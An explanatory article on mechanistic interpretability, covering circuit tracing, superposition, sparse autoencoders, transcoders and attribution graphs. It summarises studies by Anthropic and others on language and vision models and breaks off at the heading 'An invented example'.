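# Circuit tracing with sparse activations: detecting the concepts at work inside language and image models

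## Activations, concepts and circuits

Circuit tracing is a method for finding out how a trained neural network produces a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. A researcher takes one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and represents the network's internal activity on it as a small number of active units that a person can often name. The researcher then works out which of those units influence which others, and which influence the output. The aim is to learn which concepts the network uses for that input. For example, a network may have an internal representation of water but identify a boat without using it.

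### The parts of a transformer

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which is fixed after training, then adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input. "Activation" also refers to the whole vector of numbers that a layer produces.

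Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. For example, it might split "The boat left the harbour" into five tokens, one per word. Each token's vector is the start of its residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

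Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head at "harbour" might, for example, copy information across from "boat". If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, a head adds the following vector at token $i$:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ determine how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head reads and writes. The source of the information is therefore set separately from its content. In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

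The other part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each position separately. It passes the residual stream at that position through a layer of neurons and adds the result back. In the simplest version, neuron $k$ has the activation $a_k = \text{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$ and contributes $a_k$ times its own fixed output vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

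Image models work in much the same way. A typical vision transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector and serves as a token, with its own residual stream. Attention combines information from different patches, such as one that shows only a boat's hull and another that shows only water. Patches have no reading order, so each can draw on all the others. The model's final output is a logit for each of its labels, such as "boat".

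### Concepts as directions in the latent space

The latent space of a layer is the space of all activation vectors the layer can produce. If each vector has 768 numbers, the layer represents every input as a point in a 768-dimensional space. Much interpretability research is based on the idea that concepts are directions in this space, so a point further along the "boat" direction represents an input in which boats are more prominent.

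The best-known evidence comes from vectors for single words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general idea as a sum. If concept $i$ has the direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation vector is

$$x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Only this last step is linear, and computing the strength of "boat" from raw pixels can be very nonlinear. A plausible reason for networks to store the result in this form is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in a single step.

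The idea seems to carry over to images. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, generated a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and ran all three through a vision transformer. The vectors for the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector for the third. Photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together gave the same result. Over ten such examples the match was significantly better than a baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$), whereas adding the raw pixels gave no such match ($p \approx 0.88$). Subtracting "ball" from "pink ball" gave a direction for "pink" that turned "elephant" into something close to "pink elephant". Ten examples in one model are a small sample, and they don't show that every concept has a direction.

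The coordinate axes of the residual stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are different. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage concepts to line up with single neurons during training. If every concept did so, one could interpret a model by labelling its neurons one at a time.

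### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons can be labelled cleanly. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an older image classifier without attention, and found neurons that respond to curves at one particular angle. But they also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, they generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron like this, which responds to several apparently unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make it much harder to follow a computation from neuron to neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

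The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap, a concept that is present also produces a weak signal along the directions close to its own. This does little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs, because then they seldom interfere.

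Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to store five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a concept present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but the positive ones remain as noise unless something else filters them out.

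Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far this carries over to large networks. In one suggestive case, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars and little else. It responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network mixed the car signal with other things after it already had a clean car neuron, which fits the idea of saving neurons. A shortage of neurons may not be the only cause, though. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise by accident in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

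Polysemanticity led most researchers to stop interpreting single neurons and look for better units of analysis. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this move as the field's current consensus, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are more usable than this consensus implies.

### When a concept is operative

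Suppose a vision transformer labels a photograph "boat", and someone asks whether it did so because of the water. This question combines three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that water can be *decoded* from the activations. To show this, researchers run a few thousand photographs through the model, some with water and some without, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using the activations of one layer. If the probe also sorts new photographs correctly, the activations contain information about whether water is present, but this doesn't show whether later layers use it.

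Water is *active* on a photograph when the model's representation of water responds to that photograph. A representation that responds reliably to water across thousands of pictures should still stay near zero for a boat on a trailer in a car park. Superposition makes activity harder to judge, because a weak reading along the water direction may be interference from something else.

Finally, the water representation may *change the output*, which only an intervention can show. A researcher suppresses the representation while the model processes a harbour scene, changes as little else as possible, and measures the score for "boat". A drop in the score means that water contributed to it. If the score doesn't change, it probably depended on something else, such as the hull.

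A concept is operative when its internal representation is active on the input and causally affects the output. Whether it is operative therefore depends on the particular input and output. For example, the concept "water" may have no effect on the label "boat" but a large effect on the label "harbour". Several concepts, such as "hull" and "water", can be operative at once and to different degrees.

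The boat example comes from a real case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older statistical method that involves no neural network, on a standard collection of photographs. Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77 percent for the network and 71 percent for the older method. Heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed showed that the network relied on the boat's silhouette, while the older method relied on the water at the bottom of the picture. The older method classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane, while the outline of the wreck still gave the network evidence for a boat. A sailing boat on a trailer, an example from *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), should cause a classifier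 that relies on water to fail in the same way.

A heatmap is fairly weak evidence of cause, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also altered the horse pictures. About a fifth of them carried a small source tag in a corner. Removing the tag greatly lowered the older method's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older method's classification from "car" to "horse". The network also relied on an irrelevant cue, as it partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that preprocessing had added around the image. Such experiments establish that something in the picture matters, but they don't locate the representation inside the model that carries the effect, or the steps between that representation and the label. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, which no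 method could do in 2019.

### Circuits and their history

A circuit is an attempt at such a chain. It is a subgraph of the network, made up of units and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. The units may be neurons or features. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept a person can name. For the boat, a circuit might run from units for curved edges and planking to a unit for hulls, and from there to the label, with a second branch running from ripples through water. Each connection has a sign and a strength, which can be used to predict how much each branch should matter. Researchers can test the circuit by cutting the water branch and checking whether the score for "boat" falls by about the predicted amount.

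Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, started this line of work in 2020 with circuits of neurons in InceptionV1, which they identified directly from the weights. A curve detector, for example, receives positive weights from simpler detectors of the same orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. A larger, four-layer circuit processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other before merging into neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues presented their general claims as deliberately speculative, including the claim that similar circuits form in different models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic applied the approach to transformers. They could explain a good deal about very small attention-only models, but reported much less success with MLPs and called this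 a major weakness of their work.

Sparse features made it easier to study MLPs. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. Such features are good for describing a network's state but awkward for tracing a computation, because each one typically mixes a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) with transcoders, which replace an MLP's neurons by learning to predict its output from its input through a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to features that can write to many layers at once, and used them to draw attribution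 graphs, which show how the active features for a single prompt contribute to one another and to the output. They studied a small 18-layer model, and a companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let outside researchers produce such graphs for popular models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

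## Turning dense activations into sparse features

Researchers obtain features by training a second network on the activations of the model they want to study. They can read each activation vector directly, but if the superposition hypothesis holds, the vector combines concept directions that they don't know, at strengths they don't know either. Klindt and colleagues point to a result from signal processing, called compressed sensing, that makes the problem look solvable. Under certain conditions, one can recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of their weighted sums, as long as most of the original numbers are zero.

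### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in one activation vector, turns it into a much longer vector with only a few nonzero entries, and rebuilds the original from those entries. Each entry is the activation of one feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor and used activations from 500 million tokens of web text.

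The first half of an SAE is the encoder. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which give it a score on the activation vector $x$:

$$z_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i$$

An activation function then sets most of the scores to zero, and what remains is the feature's activation $a_i$. A plain SAE uses a ReLU, so $a_i = \max(z_i, 0)$. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose the number of active features in advance. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

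$$a_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A threshold is a good way to remove the noise that superposition produces. In the pentagon of five concepts, a threshold of 0.4 removes the false readings of about 0.31 and leaves the true one at 1. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 also removes them, but it lowers the true reading to 0.69.

The second half is the decoder. Each feature has a fixed decoder vector $d_i$, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the activations:

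$$\hat{x} = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Apart from the constant $b$, this is the sum that describes superposition, with the decoder vectors as estimates of the concept directions. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the biases together to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because $k$ already limits the number of active features. With an L1 penalty, researchers usually hold the decoder vectors at length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by making all activations smaller and all decoder vectors longer, without making the code sparser.

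An SAE needs both the reconstruction loss and the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many features as dimensions could copy its input, using one feature for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. Without the reconstruction loss, it could set every activation to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a general limit that remains even with both terms. Without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training data. For example, an SAE trained only on photographs of boats afloat might learn a single feature for boat and water.

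The procedure is the same for images, with one activation vector per patch. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP, a vision model that learns from pictures and their captions. One feature responds to Rio de Janeiro's urban landscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then looked for a similar feature in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions. The best candidate also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the photographs that activated it most in a large general collection showed lamps. A feature that seems to represent a concept on a few hand-picked examples can therefore represent something else.

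### An example with three concepts in a plane

Suppose a latent space has two dimensions and has to hold three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose also that an SAE uses the right directions, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, as both encoder and decoder vectors, with a ReLU and no biases.

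If only the first concept is active, at strength 1, then $x = d_1$. The scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into the code (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns $d_1$, so the reconstruction is exact. The same holds for any single concept at any strength.

If the first and second concepts are both active, then $x = d_1 + d_2$, which also has length 1. The correct code would be (1, 1, 0). But each concept has a component of −0.5 along the other's direction, which lowers the other's score. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The SAE identifies the right two concepts at half their strength, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length.

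Different encoder weights would not solve the problem. To get every single concept and every pair right, the first feature's score would have to stay the same when the second or third concept is added to the first. But the directions $d_2$ and $d_3$ span the plane, so a score that doesn't respond to either of them can't respond to the first concept either. When all three concepts are active, their vectors add up to zero, so the activation vector is identical to one with no concepts, and no method could tell the two cases apart.

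An SAE therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once. A real latent space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps are much smaller and many more concepts can be active together before the errors become serious.

The L1 penalty has two side effects in this example. The first is shrinkage, which makes activations too small. When $x = d_1$, the loss $(1 - a_1)^2 + \lambda a_1$ is smallest at $a_1 = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the best activation is 0.95 instead of 1. The second is that the penalty favours merging concepts that always occur together. If the first two concepts do, a single feature pointing along $d_1 + d_2$ can rebuild their sum with an activation of 1, whereas two separate features need a total of 2.

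### Transcoders

SAE features are awkward for tracing a computation through an MLP. Suppose one SAE finds a "water" feature in the MLP's input and another finds a "harbour" feature in its output. Thousands of neurons lie between the two, each with its own nonlinear function. One of them might compute ReLU(water + hull − 1). Adding water at strength 1 raises this neuron from 0 to 1 if a hull is present at strength 1, but leaves it at 0 if there is no hull. The effect of water on harbour therefore depends on what else is in the picture, so no fixed number can describe the connection.

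A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$:

$$a_i = \text{act}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{y} = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Here "act" is any of the activation functions above, and the reconstruction loss is $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$. When feature $s$ is active, it adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. A feature $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector, so the direct contribution of $s$ to the score of $t$ is

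$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The term in brackets is the same for every input. The only nonlinear step is the activation function of $t$, which comes after all the contributions are added up. Attention and normalisation complicate this somewhat, but there are no longer thousands of neurons in between.

Transcoder features also seem easier to label. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared transcoders with SAEs on several small language models. They had a language model describe each feature from examples, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features of which 32 could be active at a time, the average score was 74.6 percent for the SAE and 85.4 percent for the transcoder. The transcoder's reconstruction was slightly less accurate, and replacing the MLP's output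 with it raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23 percent, compared with 1.10 percent for the SAE.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because a transcoder with only 32 active features can react to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, whereas an MLP can react along many more. They therefore added a direct linear path from input to output, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$. With this "skip transcoder", the loss rose by only 0.73 percent and the descriptions scored 86.4 percent. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the loss rose by 0.53 percent, compared with 1.60 percent for an SAE. The drawback for circuit tracing is that whatever goes through the skip path bypasses the named features. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting that path to future work.

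### Cross-layer transcoders

If each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often turns up in several layers in a row, with each copy activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with a single feature, although it may also skip steps that the model really takes. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In the version by Ameisen and colleagues, the feature activations at layer $\ell$ are

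$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

and the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a model with 20 layers, for example, a feature at layer 5 has one encoder vector and 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 5 to 20. Training fits all layers at once, with the loss

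$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|d_i^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

$\|d_i^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Including it in the penalty prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant $c$ determines how quickly. Once a feature is clearly active, a stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty is close to a count of active features and shrinks activations less than an L1 penalty does.

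The additional decoder vectors make CLTs large. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one Nvidia H100 processor would take roughly 210 hours with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. They found CLTs at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

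Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged across layers, was about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average, but its error was higher, at 21.7 percent. In both cases, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on a typical token. For a given model, the error fell as the number of features grew, and Ameisen and colleagues think part of the remaining error arises because the dictionaries are too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might represent.

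### Splitting and absorption

These losses favour accurate reconstruction with few active features, and none of them contains a term for concepts. Researchers label the features after training, usually by looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active. Whether the features correspond to concepts therefore has to be tested empirically.

One common problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow features take the place of a single broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but the CLT only had features that responded to some of them, and features tended to be less general in larger CLTs. Each narrow feature may still have a sensible meaning, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next. But a larger dictionary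 reduces the error while moving the features further from the level at which people describe what the model is doing.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion" because the sparsity penalty favors a lower total activation. If the two concepts have directions at right angles and both are present at strength 1, separate features need a total activation of 2. A "lion" feature whose decoder vector combines both directions needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector just as well. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

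Absorption can mislead anyone who uses features to find the concepts a model is using. If the feature for words starting with L stays at zero on "lion", the model may still be using the first letter, because the "lion" feature may include that information. Transcoders don't seem to help, since Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in them as in SAEs, although their measurements were noisy.

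Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE as a remedy. It arranges features in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from features outside it. The smallest group has room only for general features. If "starts with L" is in this group and "lion" is not, the general feature has to be active on "lion", because nothing else in the group can supply its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this approach may help, as may methods that find relations among features after training.

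Some of the mismatch may not come from training. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both human concepts and SAE features as sets of inputs, and ask when the two sets can be the same. A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in the latent space. If other things surround a concept, no single feature can isolate it, but several features together might, since each can exclude a different part of the surroundings. A group of features also fails if the smallest convex region around the concept contains other things. This can happen with hierarchies, where the group would have to separate sports cars from all other cars. Zhang and colleagues prove what suitable features could do, but not whether training finds them. In their framework, a feature that responds to both tigers and cars could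 also be one coherent set that people have no word for.

### Different training runs find different features

If SAEs uncovered the model's own concepts, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the average similarity within pairs. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is not strict, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

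Only 42 percent of the features met the criterion for being shared between the two SAEs. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the proportion was 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. An SAE can thus miss features that are easy to interpret and that another run would have found.

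The amount of overlap depends on the SAE's design and training. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90 percent of features shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides the latent space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, a "water" feature can still help explain a photograph, even if another run divides water into "ripples" and "open sea". But the number of features in a circuit and the boundaries between them may depend partly on the seed. Paulo and Belrose studied SAEs, so their results don't show how much the seed affects graphs from CLTs.

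### Tests against random baselines

Researchers usually treat features as meaningful if their descriptions predict their activity well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers of the same overall scale. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The trained version scored higher in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed in larger models. As a control, they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

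Language itself may explain part of the result. Any given word is absent from most sentences, so text is sparse before a network processes it. If the input to a layer is $x = f_1 W_1 + f_2 W_2 + \dots$, multiplying it by a random matrix $M$ gives $f_1 (M W_1) + f_2 (M W_2) + \dots$. The multiplication changes the directions $W_i$ but not the strengths $f_i$, which stay sparse. An SAE can therefore find a "lion" feature in a random network only because the word "lion" appears in the text.

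Heap and colleagues also measured whether each feature responded to one particular token or to many different ones. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models. A "say during" feature that is active before many different words would be better evidence of learning than a "lion" feature active only on "lion".

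Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data, for which they knew the correct features. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to represent concepts, and built activation vectors with an average of 20 active directions each. They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three, including the Matryoshka SAE, recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the concepts, and the others found 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the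 most common.

This is a reason not to treat a low reconstruction error as proof that the features are right. The test is hard because 20 concepts are active in only 100 dimensions. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B in the same study had 160 features active in 2,304 dimensions, which is about a third as crowded. But the test is easier in another way, because its artificial concepts were independent, while real ones often occur together, which makes them harder to separate.

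Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, against 85 percent for normal ones, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. The restriction was fairly loose, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting point, so training could still determine up to 36 percent of a vector's squared length. With fixed random decoder vectors, the SAE explained only 58 percent of the variance. As Korznikov and colleagues say, the results are a criticism of the usual tests more than of SAEs. They didn't test transcoders.

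Circuit tracing doesn't rely on labels and reconstruction alone, because researchers can also change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind, trying to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The loosely restricted SAEs did as well as normal ones, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72, while SAEs with fixed random decoder vectors scored between 0.57 and 0.62. But the test involves training a filter that selects which of the tens of thousands of features to change. A successful edit therefore shows that some combination of features represents the country, but not that any single feature does.

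## Linking active features into an attribution graph

A transcoder applied to one input produces a list of active features at every token or patch. The list suggests which concepts may be at work, but doesn't show how they are connected. To trace the connections, researchers build a stand-in for the network in which features affect one another through simple addition. They can then split each feature's activity into contributions from earlier parts of the computation, and these contributions form the edges of an attribution graph.

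### The replacement model

The simplest stand-in is the replacement model, a copy of the network in which the transcoders' predictions replace the MLPs' outputs and attention works as before. Errors build up in this copy. The features at each layer were trained on the original network's residual stream, but here they receive a stream that earlier predictions have distorted, so their own predictions tend to get worse.

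Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest CLT for their 18-layer model, the two agreed on about 50 percent of prompts, which is too low to make the replacement model a good basis for explaining a particular prediction. The test used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with a confidence below 80 percent. This filter removes the easiest tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

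### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second stand-in, the local replacement model, separately for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on every other;
- the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the network divides the residual stream to keep its size under control before each layer reads it;
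- the errors, meaning the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction, at every layer and position.

The local replacement model uses the features as before but treats all three as constants. Adding the errors back corrects every prediction, so the local replacement model's activations and logits match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

This match is not evidence that the features are good, because a CLT with no active features would also produce it. The errors would then contain the whole output of every MLP. The match is also not evidence that the two models would respond the same way to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

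Holding attention and normalisation constant leaves each feature's activation function as the only nonlinear step. Normally, a change in the residual stream also changes where the heads attend and how much normalisation divides by, so its effect isn't proportional to its size. Once the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are fixed, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed numbers and matrices and adds up the results, and normalisation only multiplies by a constant. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows which information attention moved between positions, but not why.

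### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node. An embedding node stands for the vector at the start of an input token's residual stream. A feature node stands for one feature active at one position, so a feature active on two tokens appears twice. An error node stands for the error at one layer and position. An output node stands for the logit of a possible next token. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for drawing these graphs. By default, the library includes output nodes for the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer already account for 95 percent of the probability.

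Edges start at embedding, feature or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them. The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight is the amount that one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's score before the activation function. It has three factors:

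$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t$$

The decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source writes to the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector $e_t$ is the direction the target responds to. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's position and layer, with attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs all held constant. The sum is over layers because a CLT feature writes to several of them. If the target is an output node, the direction that determines the token's logit replaces $e_t$.

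The Jacobian is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's matrices $W_O W_V$. No path goes through an MLP. If the source affects the target through a third feature, that effect appears as two separate edges. The simpler formula for transcoders, $a_s (d_s \cdot e_t)$, applies when the source writes to a single layer and the only path is the residual stream.

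Because every step is linear, the score of a feature before its activation function, called its preactivation, is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from any constant bias:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Hanna and colleagues explain that a single backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it, so nobody has to list the paths. This is the same procedure that computes derivatives in training. Repeating it for each target fills in the graph. The amount of computation grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the outputs and work backwards, each time expanding the nodes that seem most influential so far.

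### An invented example

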